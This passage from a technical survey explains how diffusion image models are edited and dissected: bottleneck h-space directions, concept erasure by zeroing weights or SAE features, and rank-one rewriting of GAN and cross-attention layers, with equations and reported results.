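If the same Δε is added at every step and the denoiser's predictions otherwise stay the same, the total change is Δε multiplied by the decrease in s over the run. From ᾱ = 0.50, where s is 1, to the clean image, where s is 0, the image moves by the whole of Δε, however many steps the sampler takes. A real denoiser responds to the altered image, so the true total may be smaller or larger, but a change that cancels within each step does not necessarily cancel over the whole run.

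Kwon and colleagues tested whole runs by adding random noise to ε̂ in both terms, and the final image looked the same. This is a weak test, however, because the denoiser learned to remove random noise. A consistent shift towards a smile might survive.

### The asymmetric edit

To avoid the cancellation, Kwon and colleagues edit only P. Their asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp) runs the U-Net twice per step. One run adds a shift Δhₜ to the bottleneck activations hₜ and supplies the noise prediction for P. The other run is unaltered and supplies the prediction for D:

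xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · P(ε̂ given hₜ + Δhₜ) + D(ε̂ given hₜ)

Kwon and colleagues found Δhₜ using CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors in a shared space. Training compared the change from the original predicted clean image to the edited one with the change from the text "face" to the text "smiling face". It favoured edits where the two changes pointed the same way, and a penalty on pixel differences discouraged other alterations. Optimising a separate shift for every timestep was slow, so they trained a small network that computes Δhₜ from hₜ and t. This took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards with 1,000 images, and the diffusion model stayed frozen.

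The edit applies only during the early part of the run, called the editing interval. Kwon and colleagues chose its end using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. They ended the interval when the distance between the original photograph and its predicted clean image had fallen to about 0.33, since nearly all visible attributes are present by then. Attributes that need larger changes get a longer interval. For a smile, the edit runs from t = 1,000 to t = 513, and for a Frida Kahlo self-portrait it continues to t = 321. A shorter interval barely changed the attribute, and one that was too long damaged the image.

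After the editing interval, sampling continues without the edit. From t = 167 onwards in the face model, the sampler also mixes in fresh noise, in a phase called quality boosting. This cleans up a slight graininess that DDIM leaves even in unedited images. The smile remains after about 500 timesteps without further editing, so later steps do not always undo an early change.

Every step puts the full shift into P, so the total change grows with the number of steps. Kwon and colleagues trained with 40 steps and generated with 1,000, so they multiplied each shift by 40/1,000 and obtained similar smiles.

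Haas and colleagues found that bottleneck edits can change meaning without the asymmetry. They added Δhₜ to the bottleneck for both P and D, with one U-Net run per step, and could still change pose, age and expression. In their comparison, applying the edit to P alone only made it stronger. They mostly used a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, which gives D a smaller weight. In the example above, this leaves 0.055 of the shift instead of 0.028, so weaker cancellation may explain part of their success.

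### The evidence for the claimed properties

Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space has the properties that made GAN latent spaces useful for editing. Their evidence is mostly example images.

A bottleneck shift optimised to make the face in one photograph smile also made other faces smile, while a shift of the predicted noise ε̂ optimised in the same way distorted them. Averaging the bottleneck shifts from 20 images produced almost the same edits.

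In tests of linearity, multiplying the smile shift by different amounts made the smile weaker or stronger. Negative multiples, which were not used in training the small network, reduced the smile. Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" produced faces with all three attributes.

They also claim that h-space is robust. A random shift as large as the smile shift changed the image only slightly, and one three times as large produced varied but realistic images. Haas and colleagues also found that small shifts in random directions had little effect, but larger ones quickly degraded the image. Robustness therefore depends on the size of the shift and perhaps on the model.

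The claim of consistency across timesteps matters most for dissection because it might mean that a channel keeps its role throughout the run. Kwon and colleagues averaged the smile shift over all timesteps in the editing interval and used that average at every step. The results were almost identical, with occasional small differences in details such as hair. However, the individual shifts moved further from the average as generation went on, and differences were more noticeable for attributes outside the training data, such as turning a photograph into a Pixar character.

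The activations vary more than the shifts. In *Decoding Diffusion*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) recorded bottleneck activations and found them noisy and inconsistent from step to step. In *Unleashing the Potential of the Semantic Latent Space in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to pairs of hazy and clear photographs of the same scenes. With little noise (low t), the two photographs of a scene had similar activations. At higher t, the activations grouped by haze instead of by scene, and with almost pure noise, neither grouping remained. These findings don't contradict Kwon and colleagues, because the difference between a smiling and an unsmiling face can stay the same while the activations for both faces change. But a direction that works at every timestep doesn't show that any channel has a constant meaning.

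The bottleneck edits did produce convincing pictures. Kwon and colleagues asked 80 people to compare them with edits by DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole diffusion model for each attribute. The participants preferred the bottleneck edits in 94.9% of comparisons for ordinary facial attributes, 76.8% for churches and 63.1% for attributes outside the training data. Kwon and colleagues had to train the DiffusionCLIP models for the ordinary facial attributes themselves.

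### Ways of finding directions

CLIP finds a direction only for an attribute someone has already named. Haas and colleagues also looked for directions without naming them first. They used a face model whose bottleneck has 512 channels of 8 × 8 numbers, or 32,768 numbers per timestep. They generated many faces, saved these numbers and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a collection varies most. Several of the leading directions changed pose, gender, age or smile, while random directions of the same length did not. The directions were harder to interpret for churches and bedrooms. Faces in the training data are aligned, so eyes and mouths are always in about the same place, which probably makes it easier for one direction to have the same effect on every image.

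Principal components show how images differ from one another, so they tend to miss small changes such as closed eyes. To find these, Haas and colleagues measured which changes to the bottleneck have the largest effect on the denoiser's output for a particular image. They used the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the bottleneck activations:

J = ∂ε̂ / ∂h

The Jacobian's leading right singular vectors are the directions in which a small change to h affects the output most. The full matrix would be enormous, so the method finds these vectors by repeated multiplication, without storing the matrix. The search found directions that open or close the eyes and mouth or raise the eyebrows. A mask can restrict it to one region of the image. Each direction came from a single face but had a similar effect on others.

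When labels are available, the calculation is simpler. Haas and colleagues used a classifier to pick out the generated images with the most and least of an attribute, and subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other. But the resulting direction also includes any other traits that tend to accompany the attribute. Their eyeglasses direction raised CLIP's score for glasses by 0.32 and changed its score for age by 0.68, presumably because older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often.

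To separate two attributes with directions v₁ and v₂, they removed from v₁ the part that lies along v₂:

v = v₁ − (⟨v₁, v₂⟩ / ‖v₂‖²) · v₂

After they did this for four other attributes at once, the eyeglasses direction's effect on age fell from 0.68 to 0.13 and its effect on gender from 0.66 to 0.07, while its effect on glasses rose to 0.38. But its effect on hats also rose, from 0.14 to 0.36, so directions at right angles in the bottleneck can still have overlapping effects on the image.

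*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts a GAN method that learns a set of directions without labels. The adapted method generates an image twice from the same starting noise, once normally and once with a randomly chosen direction and strength. A second network predicts from both images which direction and strength produced the difference. Training the directions and this network together favours directions with effects that are easy to tell apart. However, turning every image into the same meaningless pattern also makes the prediction easier. This happened with handwritten digits until Zhang and colleagues added a discriminator that penalised unrealistic images. Their method keeps the asymmetric edit, and people still have to look at the results to name each direction.

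This training takes a lot of computation and memory because the error signal must travel back through every denoising step, whereas in a GAN it travels back through the generator once. Zhang and colleagues saved memory by storing only the images between steps and recalculating the rest one step at a time.

In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) used the bottleneck only to choose edits, which they then made to the noisy image xₜ. They looked for changes to xₜ that strongly affect the bottleneck features. Because the skip connections also carry features computed from xₜ, such an edit can reach the output through them as well as through the bottleneck.

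In text-to-image models, directions can come from prompts. Zeng and colleagues recorded the bottleneck activations for 24,700 captions of food photographs and found clusters for concepts such as pots of soup and square dishes. Each cluster's average served as a direction, named automatically from the captions. Adding the pot direction to the bottleneck while the model generated "a photo of food" produced a pot, and adding the square-dish direction as well produced a square pot.

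### Moving without changing the length

Most of these methods add a vector to the bottleneck activation vector, which usually changes its length as well as its direction. For example, adding the perpendicular vector (−2, 1.5) to (3, 4) gives (1, 5.5), which increases the length from 5 to 5.59.

The bottleneck vector's length matters because the decoder combines the bottleneck with the skip connections. In *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024) found that, across many images, this length correlated with the length of the matching skip features. The coefficient was roughly 0.3 or more at most timesteps and much higher near the start of generation. It was about zero when the bottleneck and skip features came from different images. When they blended the bottlenecks of two images, they got fewer artifacts if they first gave both vectors the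 same length and then moved along an arc between them.

*GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this geometry to bring controls from a GAN into a diffusion model. The controls come from StyleSpace, the set of numbers that each scale one channel in StyleGAN2's generator. Adjusting some of these numbers changes a single visible property, so they are similar to the units in GAN dissection.

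For each training photograph, StyleGAN2 produces an approximate copy and a second copy with one control changed. Sun and colleagues add the same noise to the photograph and both copies, run the U-Net on each and record the three bottleneck vectors. The change from the first copy to the second shows what the control does, without the copying errors that both share. They express this change as a movement across the surface of a sphere, carry it over to the photograph's own position and train a network to predict it from the control, the timestep and the photograph's activations. Once trained, the network needs no edited copy. If p is the photograph's bottleneck vector scaled to length 1 and u is the predicted direction, also of length 1 and at right angles to p, moving by an angle θ gives

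h′ = ‖h‖ · (cos θ · p + sin θ · u)

and the length stays at ‖h‖. Sun and colleagues report better image quality and more selective edits than the methods they compared. Their approach does require a StyleGAN2 trained on the same kind of image, so it borrows the GAN's controls and doesn't show that the diffusion model has equivalents of its own. They describe h-space as lacking explicit, reusable control coordinates.

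### How far the comparison with GANs holds

In a Progressive GAN, replacing one layer's feature map replaces the entire image. In a diffusion model, Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two faces at every timestep and left the starting noise and any noise added during sampling unchanged. The two images exchanged high-level properties such as gender but kept their backgrounds.

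Jeong and colleagues replaced one image's bottleneck activations with another's, in P only. The result showed the person from the second image with the colours and background of the first, but it was badly distorted. Adding the second image's activations to the first's caused much less distortion. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the colours and background come from other parts of the network, such as the skip connections.

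These swaps probably overstate what the bottleneck does within a single step. The first swap changes the noisy image, and the encoder computes the next step's skip features from that changed image, so they already contain some information about the other person. Swapping at only one timestep and examining the predicted clean image would better separate the bottleneck's effect from that of the skip features.

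The limits of bottleneck editing mostly fit this picture. Kwon and colleagues report that their edits rarely change the overall style or the objects around the main subject. Some information about style does reach the bottleneck, though. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), a study of style transfer, found that the activations for paintings by different artists formed separate clusters at all four noise levels tested. Kwon and colleagues also tried a model trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of object, and found that h-space was not divided by class. A single orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange had different activations, so they had to train each edit on a group of similar-looking images. Similarly, dogs in Kadkhodaie and colleagues' model clustered by pose rather than breed.

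A direction can also change more of the bottleneck than a unit can. In the face model of Haas and colleagues, ablating one channel would change 64 of the bottleneck's 32,768 numbers, while a smile direction can change all of them. The small network in Asyrp calculates each shift by mixing all 512 channels at every position. A smile direction could still depend mainly on a few channels. To test this, a researcher could keep only the 20 channels that contribute most to the direction, set the rest of the shift to zero and see whether the face still smiles.

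## Can switching off a few neurons remove a concept?

Setting 20 of 512 units to zero removed about half of the tree pixels from a GAN's church pictures. In diffusion models, most of the comparable experiments come from research on concept erasure, or how to stop a trained model from producing nudity, a living artist's style or a particular object. Several erasure methods almost eliminate the target from the finished images by zeroing a tiny part of the network. But that part is rarely a unit in the sense of GAN dissection, and zeroing it usually makes the model worse at generating other concepts too.

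### What the methods call a neuron

In Cones and ConceptPrune, two of the best-known methods, "neuron" means a single weight. Each output of a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 300 outputs has 300,000 weights. Ablating one input unit removes its effect on all 300 outputs, whereas zeroing a single weight removes that unit's effect on only one of them.

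A weight has no activation map, so researchers can't compare it with the outline of a tree. It also applies at every position in the image and at every timestep, so zeroing it affects the whole image for the entire run unless the researcher restores the original value partway through.

### Comparing activity with and without the concept

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) searched the feed-forward blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for weights to remove. The U-Net has 16 of these blocks, each made of two fully connected layers that process every image position separately. The first layer computes a vector h of hidden units, and the second multiplies h by a weight matrix W. Only the weights in W are candidates for removal.

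To find the weights for parachutes, the method runs the model on prompts such as "a parachute in a garden" and on reference prompts such as "a garden", from the same starting noise and for 50 steps. At each step, the weight from hidden unit j to output i gets the score

S(i,j) = |W(i,j)| · ‖h(j)‖

where ‖h(j)‖ is the overall size of the hidden unit's activations across all prompts and image positions. The method selects a weight at that step if it meets two conditions. Its score for the parachute prompts must be in the top 2% among the weights leading to the same output, and that score must be higher than its score for the reference prompts. A weight of −0.3 from a unit with activation size 10 for parachutes and 6 otherwise would score 3 and 1.8, so it would meet the second condition.

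Because |W(i,j)| appears in both scores, the second condition depends only on whether the hidden unit is more active when the prompt mentions a parachute. Either all the weights from a hidden unit meet this condition or none do, so ConceptPrune is closer to selecting units than its definition of a neuron suggests.

The method then zeroes every weight selected in at least one of roughly the first ten steps. Chavhan and colleagues take the success of this short window as a sign that objects and styles form early. However, the weights stay zeroed for all 50 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that intervening only in the early steps would be enough.

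The test used 500 generated images for each of ten kinds of object, and an image classifier, ResNet-50, identified the main object in each image. After erasure, the classifier recognised the erased object in 1.8% of images on average, and the other objects in 80.4%. The selected weights made up less than 3% of the matrices searched and about 0.12% of the whole model. Erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, also removed a few related breeds.

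As a rough control for Van Gogh's style, they also removed the weights that were more active for the reference prompts. The object disappeared and the style stayed, the reverse of the usual result. This is good evidence that the scores separate style from object, although it consists only of example images.

### Predicting what a removal would do

ConceptPrune can give a weight a high score because its input is active, even if removing the weight would change little. In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) instead estimate the effect of removal. Their method, CAD, starts from a number J that measures how strongly the model expresses a concept. They assume that each weight contributes a fixed amount to J, so the effect of removing several weights is the sum of their separate effects.

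One could measure these contributions by switching off random sets of weights many times and fitting a linear model to the results. In earlier work on image classifiers, explaining a single prediction this way took 100,000 masked runs. If each run generated an image in 50 steps, one concept would require 5 million denoiser calls, or 10 million with classifier-free guidance.

CAD replaces the masked runs with a first-order approximation:

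J(w) − J(w with wᵢ = 0) ≈ wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ

If a weight is 0.2 and J rises at a rate of 3 as the weight increases, removing it should lower J by about 0.6. A forward and a backward pass through the denoiser give the gradient for every weight at once.

The choice of J saves computation too. For erasure, Nguyen and colleagues generate images of the concept, add noise at various timesteps, and measure how far the predicted noise for a prompt such as "church" differs from the predicted noise for an empty prompt:

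J = E‖ε̂(xₜ, ∅) − ε̂(xₜ, church)‖²

This needs only single denoising steps. With the same J, even the 100,000 masked runs would need only about 200,000 denoiser calls if each used one noisy image. Much of the 5 million calls therefore comes from assuming that J must be measured on finished pictures.

To check the approximation, Nguyen and colleagues removed small random sets of weights 1,000 times, and the predicted changes in J correlated well with the actual ones. But a random set is an easier case than the set CAD removes, because CAD picks the weights with the most extreme scores, and these may interact. In each row of every feed-forward weight matrix, CAD-Erase zeroes at most the top 0.1% of weights with positive scores. CAD-Erase took 66 seconds per object, compared with 230 seconds for ConceptPrune.

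### How completely does the object go?

Nguyen and colleagues compared both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing one class at a time. They used the same ten object classes, again with 500 images per class and ResNet-50 as the classifier. Some of their results follow, given as the percentage of images that the classifier recognised. The means are calculated from all ten classes.

| Erased class | Target, unedited | Target, ConceptPrune | Target, CAD-Erase | Others, unedited | Others, ConceptPrune | Others, CAD-Erase |
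|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 76.2 | 21.0 | 1.6 | 78.4 | 65.0 | 73.5 |
| Gas pump | 79.0 | 36.8 | 0.2 | 78.1 | 68.3 | 67.7 |
| Parachute | 96.2 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 76.2 | 62.2 | 68.9 |
| Garbage truck | 85.6 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 77.4 | 65.6 | 63.7 |
| Mean of ten | 78.2 | 13.3 | 1.8 | 78.2 | 66.0 | 71.2 |

CAD-Erase removes the target almost completely, but the other classes drop by about seven percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues had hypothesised that a few weights hold a concept and that removing them leaves other concepts unaffected. The results in the table support the first part better than the second, and they acknowledge that some of the weights probably contribute to several concepts.

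ConceptPrune does much worse in tests by Nguyen and colleagues than in its own paper. They found the paper unclear on how to combine steps, so they used a stricter rule, apparently zeroing only weights that qualified in more than half of the early steps. Removing fewer weights could explain the weaker erasure, but it should also have done less damage to the other classes, and the damage was greater. The two groups also used different versions of Stable Diffusion, and they may have measured the other classes differently. Three of the ten preservation scores in *ConceptPrune* are above 90%, but the unedited model in Nguyen and colleagues' tests drew a recognisable cassette player only 7% of the time, which limits its average over any nine classes that include cassette players to about 90%.

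A low classifier score also doesn't show what is in the picture. An image that ResNet-50 no longer classifies as a church might show a house, a meadow or a badly drawn church. In the GAN experiments, pixel counts showed that walls and windows filled the places where trees had been. The table also lacks a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen weights, a control like the one used for the flawed GAN units.

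The result also depends on the model and the layer. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, CAD-Erase lowered the church score only from 90.6% to 38.0%, although the other classes did not suffer. Nguyen and colleagues also applied CAD to other layers of version 1.4. In self-attention layers, which pass information between image positions, the mean scores were 5.3% for the target and 58.0% for other classes. In cross-attention layers, they were 25.4% and 42.3%. Zeroing weights therefore works poorly in cross-attention, although closed-form edits such as UCE rewrite weights there with little damage.

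CAD-Erase removed the model's usual response to the word "church", but other prompts could often still make it draw one. Two attacks that search for such prompts with full access to the model's weights succeeded in 40% and 48% of attempts. Against ConceptPrune, they succeeded in 84% and 76%.

### Weights whose removal strengthens a concept

A negative CAD score means that J should rise when the weight is removed. In a test called CAD-Amplify, Nguyen and colleagues changed J to the negative of the ordinary training loss on five photographs of the object. Removing the weights with the most negative scores should then help the model denoise these photographs. Doing so raised accuracy from 76.2% to 93.8% for churches, from 69.0% to 98.2% for chain saws and from 7.2% to 27.6% for cassette players. Accuracy on other classes fell by 0.4 to 4 points.

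Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these weights suppress the concept. They chose the five photographs from those that ResNet-50 classified correctly, then used ResNet-50 to judge the results. Some of the gain may therefore come from making churches look more like the classifier's typical training photographs, rather than from producing more churches. In paired examples from the same starting noise, though, the edit did add details of the object to images that the classifier had rejected.

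An earlier paper had already found weights whose removal makes something appear, though it describes them differently. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, wanted a model to draw one particular subject, such as somebody's cat, from a few photographs. They gave the cat a made-up name in the prompt and defined a loss L that falls as the model gets better at denoising the photographs. A second term in L protects the model's ability to draw other cats. They searched the weights of the key and value matrices in the attention layers and scored each weight θ by

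θ · ∂L/∂θ

A positive score means that moving the weight towards zero lowers the loss. A gradient is only reliable close to the current value, so the method shrinks the weights in small steps, adds up each weight's scores and zeroes the weights whose total exceeds a threshold. The edited model then draws the cat when the prompt contains its name.

The zeroed weights for several subjects can be combined. When Liu and colleagues zeroed the weights for both a cat and a wooden pot, the model generated the two together. With some extra fine-tuning, it could generate four subjects in one image. Only the list of weights to zero needs to be stored for each subject, which takes about a tenth of the space of an earlier method.

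Liu and colleagues call the weights concept neurons and say that they are responsible for generating the subject. This is hard to accept, because the cat appears when the weights are set to zero. CAD-Amplify uses nearly the same score, weight times gradient of a denoising loss, and by its convention the Cones weights would be negative components. Another reading is that zeroing works as a crude form of training. The model had probably never seen this cat, so it had no knowledge of it to locate, and Liu and colleagues got similar pictures when they trained the selected weights normally instead of zeroing them. Liao (2025) later selected concept neurons to teach a model one subject after another in *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, but fine-tuned them.

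The size of a weight is also a poor guide to its role. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) halved all the key and value weights in the cross-attention layers, and the model still generated cats much as before. When they kept the sizes but slightly rotated all the weight vectors of a layer, the cat changed clearly. This small demonstration covered only one concept, but it is a reason for caution about scores that multiply by |W|, such as ConceptPrune's.

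### When concepts share neurons

One study did look for units in the dissection sense. In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) compared Stable Diffusion with a copy fine-tuned to avoid a concept using ESD, an existing method. They ran both models on prompts that name the concept and measured how much each channel's activity dropped in the copy. They labelled the five channels with the largest drop in each layer as concept neurons. When they laid the activation maps over the images, these channels were active in the original model and quiet in the copy. Prompts designed to defeat the erasure activated them again, and the concept returned.

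Yang and colleagues chose not to ablate these channels because a channel may contribute to several concepts, including general ones such as colour or material. Instead, they train a mask over the individual weights. Each weight gets a number, which a steep S-shaped function turns into a multiplier between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts these numbers to reduce an erasure loss. The method then zeroes the weights whose multiplier is below a threshold, usually 0.5. They report that resistance to such prompts improved by nearly 40% for nudity and 30% for artists' styles. The experiment supports pruning as a way to erase concepts, but it doesn't test the causal role of the five channels.

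*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) similarly objects to all neuron-level erasure because a single neuron may encode several concepts, so switching it off damages more than the target. A common response is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will encode one concept, even where each neuron encodes several.

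He, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Neuron Works*, removed most nudity by suppressing what they call one neuron. This neuron is a feature of an SAE that they trained on the ninth block of the text encoder, not on the denoiser. The SAE has 3,072 features, of which 32 can be active for any token. To find the one for nudity, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts with the help of a language model, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". They kept the features that were active for the first kind of prompt but not the second, and ranked them by how often and how strongly they were active.

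During generation, the method subtracts the chosen feature's contribution from the text vectors before they reach the denoiser. On I2P, a standard set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a detector found 646 exposed body parts, including bellies and feet, in the unedited model's output. Suppressing one feature reduced this to 25, and suppressing twenty reduced it to 17. The SAE's training data included the I2P prompts, so the test was not entirely independent.

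One feature accounts for most of the effect here, but we can learn little about the denoiser from this result. A feature is a direction that can change every number in the text vector, much as a smile direction can change the whole bottleneck. Subtracting it is more like removing a word from the prompt than ablating a channel. Having one feature per concept may also be unusual, since *SAEmnesia* reports that SAEs normally spread a concept over many features. It labels the concepts during training so that each is tied to a single feature.

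Even SAE features can overlap, because their directions need not be at right angles. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, set out to protect the harmless features that suffer when the sensitive ones are removed. Their method first subtracts the sensitive features from the text vector and runs the SAE again on what is left. The harmless features whose activations change most are the coupled ones. It then removes only the part of the sensitive direction d that is at right angles to all the coupled directions:

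h̃ = h − λ · (I − QQᵀ) · d

Here the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the coupled directions, which the method protects, and λ sets the strength of the subtraction. In two dimensions, if the sensitive direction is (3, 4) and the protected one is (1, 0), the method subtracts a multiple of (0, 4) and leaves the first number unchanged. If the sensitive direction lies almost entirely in the span of the protected ones, the method has little left to subtract.

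On I2P, OrthoEraser left 5 detections, against 17 for the method of He and colleagues. Much of this gain seems to come from the choice of layer. OrthoEraser worked on the tenth layer of the text encoder, and when Shi and colleagues moved it to the ninth, it also left 17. They also report that it does less damage to other images, with an FID of 1.15 against 16.64 for the next best method, but these two numbers are probably not comparable. They define the FID as the distance from the unedited model's images, while their figures for the other methods match those that He and colleagues had published. An FID near 16 probably measures the distance from real photographs, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself scored 14.1 in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. The CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, is a fairer comparison. It was 31.33 with OrthoEraser, 31.34 for the unedited model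 and 30.87 for the method of He and colleagues.

### Ablation without insertion

GAN dissection tested units by both ablation and insertion, but the erasure studies of diffusion models almost always test only removal.

Nguyen and colleagues came closest to an insertion test when they scaled weights up instead of zeroing them. They multiplied the negative components by a constant, which should suppress the object if these weights work against it. With a factor of 2, the target's mean score fell to 3.5%, and other classes kept 70.6%, about the same as with the usual ablation of positive components. With a factor of 3, the other classes fell to 35.8%. A factor of 1.5 had no visible effect, leaving the target's mean score at 78.3%. If the contributions added up, multiplying by 1.5 should have half the effect on J of multiplying by 2. The effect on the finished image is evidently not proportional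 to the change in J, perhaps because the change must exceed some threshold before a run produces a different picture.

This is still a way to remove an object. CAD-Amplify strengthens objects, but its prompts already named them. A true counterpart to turning on door units in a GAN would add a church at a chosen spot in a picture whose prompt mentions only a meadow. Zeng and colleagues did something similar when they added a pot direction to the bottleneck for "a photo of food". Single weights are unsuitable for placing an object at a chosen spot because they act at every position, whereas a channel can be set high in one corner of the grid.

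### Choosing by the step, judging by the picture

CAD and Cones score weights by their effect on single noise predictions, for images with noise added at various timesteps. ConceptPrune uses a full run of the model, but it scores each step separately and measures activity rather than effect. All three evaluate the edit on finished images, after the altered network has run dozens of times on its own output. The scores don't account for how later steps can enlarge or undo the effect of a removal.

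The low church score shows that the selected weights together affect the final picture, but not that the ranking is right, or that the same weights would have ranked highest if the researchers had measured each weight's effect on complete images. The weights also stay at zero for the whole run, so a low score doesn't show at which steps they mattered. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an erasure method, NeurErase, that switches off neurons in the value projections of cross-attention during the early steps only.

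Li and colleagues compare complete generation runs, one with a prompt for the concept and one with an empty prompt. They record how parts of the network respond at successive steps and select the parts whose responses differ most between the two runs. The selection can therefore reflect differences that build up from step to step. However, each of their "unit neurons" is an entire linear layer, and they fine-tune the selected layers instead of switching them off.

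## How does a GAN rule edit become an edit of cross-attention weights?

Computing new values for the weights in Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers works far better than zeroing them, which erased objects poorly and damaged much else. The calculation comes from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which treated one layer of a GAN's generator as a memory and replaced a single entry, changing every image the model generated afterwards. In 2023, other researchers applied nearly the same calculation to the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters a diffusion model. The calculation has an exact solution there, but it can express fewer kinds of rule.

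### A layer as a memory

A rule in this sense links a context to what the generator draws there, such as a pointed roof at the top of a tower. Consider a convolutional layer that turns 512 channels into 256 with a 3 × 3 kernel. The 512 input numbers at one location form a key k. The layer multiplies k by its weights W to get a value v of 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 numbers, which is that location's contribution to a small patch of the output:

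v = Wk

Bau and his colleagues found that one key tends to match similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of different towers. When they rendered single values without their surroundings, recognisable shapes appeared.

If all the keys had length 1 and stood at right angles to one another, W could store up to 512 pairs without error. A generator deals with far more contexts than that, so the keys overlap and W has to be a compromise. Put the keys into the columns of a matrix K and the values into the columns of V. The W₀ that minimises the total squared error ‖V − WK‖² then satisfies

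W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ

This holds for any trained layer if the stored values are simply what the layer currently outputs.

Now suppose a chosen key k* should return a new value v*, with as little change as possible to everything else. The problem is to minimise the same error subject to W₁k* = v*. The standard method for such constraints, Lagrange multipliers, gives

W₁KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the equation for W₀ and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (W₁ − W₀)C = Λk*ᵀ, and so

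W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k* and using the constraint fixes Λ:

Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The change is a rank-one matrix, so all its rows are multiples of one vector, C⁻¹k*. That vector depends on the key and on the statistics of the other keys, but not on the new value. For any other key k, the output changes by v* − W₀k*, the change at k*, multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹k* / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the weight of features that k* shares with most keys, so the edit mainly affects locations whose keys share the distinctive features of k*.

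A real GAN layer also contains normalisation and other non-linear steps, so this formula for Λ doesn't apply directly. Bau and colleagues kept the direction C⁻¹k* and searched for Λ by gradient descent, which took about eight seconds per rule.

### What the edits did to GANs

The user defines a rule by copying and pasting. In one example, the user copied a helmet from a rider in one generated picture, pasted it onto a horse's head in another, and marked a few more horses' heads to show where the rule should apply. The edited model then put hats on horses in many poses in new pictures, which the original model never did.

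For quantitative comparisons, Bau and colleagues edited StyleGAN2 generators to make faces smile with open mouths and to replace church domes with spires. They generated 10,000 images for each edit, then used a classifier to count smiles, a segmentation network to count dome pixels that had become spires, and LPIPS to measure how much the rest of each image changed.

| Method | Faces smiling (%) | Change outside the mouth | Dome pixels replaced (%) | Change outside the domes |
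|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, restricted direction | 84.4 | 0.04 | 92.0 | 0.02 |
| One layer, any direction | 90.9 | 0.30 | 80.7 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.8 | 0.40 | 41.2 | 0.36 |
| Copying pixels to matching places | 94.8 | 0.32 | 70.0 | 0.08 |

Restricting the edit's direction mattered more than restricting it to one layer, because without the direction restriction the change outside the mouth was seven times as large. The smile edit was weak, since 78.4% of the unedited model's faces already counted as smiling. No training photograph shows trees in place of domes, but replacing domes with trees succeeded for 48.7% of dome pixels, compared with 10.2% with fine-tuning.

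Another experiment compared rewriting with dissection as ways to remove watermarks, which a GAN had learned from some of its training photographs of churches. Among 1,000 generated images, 64 had visible watermark text in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 units that best matched the text removed all the text in the middle but left 6 cases at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units left 4 and began to distort the churches. Bau and colleagues then took one image that the 30-unit ablation had cleaned and used it as the target for a rank-one edit, which removed every watermark and barely changed the churches. Text therefore seems to correspond better to a direction that combines many channels than to any set of whole channels.

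Bau and colleagues also reversed a rule that connects distant objects. A kitchen generator draws reflections on tables when there are bright windows. They used window units found by dissection to generate 15 kitchens with and without windows, and marked the reflections. They then looked for a rank-one change to one layer that would swap bright reflections for dim ones. In their example images, adding a window to the edited model's kitchens made the table darker.

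### From image locations to words

A text-to-image model has a more convenient memory than a GAN because each cross-attention layer computes its attention keys and values from the text embeddings by matrix multiplication, with no non-linear step. The word "key" has two meanings here. In the comparison with the GAN, the text embedding is the memory's key, and the attention keys and values are both its outputs.

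| Part of the memory | GAN | Text-to-image diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| What is looked up | Features at one image location | Text embedding of one token |
| What comes back | Patch of output features | Attention key or attention value |
| Matrix that changes | Weights of one convolutional layer | Key and value projections of the cross-attention layers |
| How to find the change | Gradient descent in a fixed direction | Exact formula |

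Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used this memory to change what a model assumes when the prompt leaves something open, for example that roses are red. Their method, TIME, takes a source prompt such as "a pack of roses" and a destination prompt such as "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder mixes information between words, so the embedding of "roses" in the destination prompt carries some of the meaning of "blue". TIME discards the embedding of "blue" itself. It pairs each source embedding cᵢ with the embedding cᵢ* of the same word in the destination prompt and minimises

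Σ‖W′cᵢ − Wcᵢ*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

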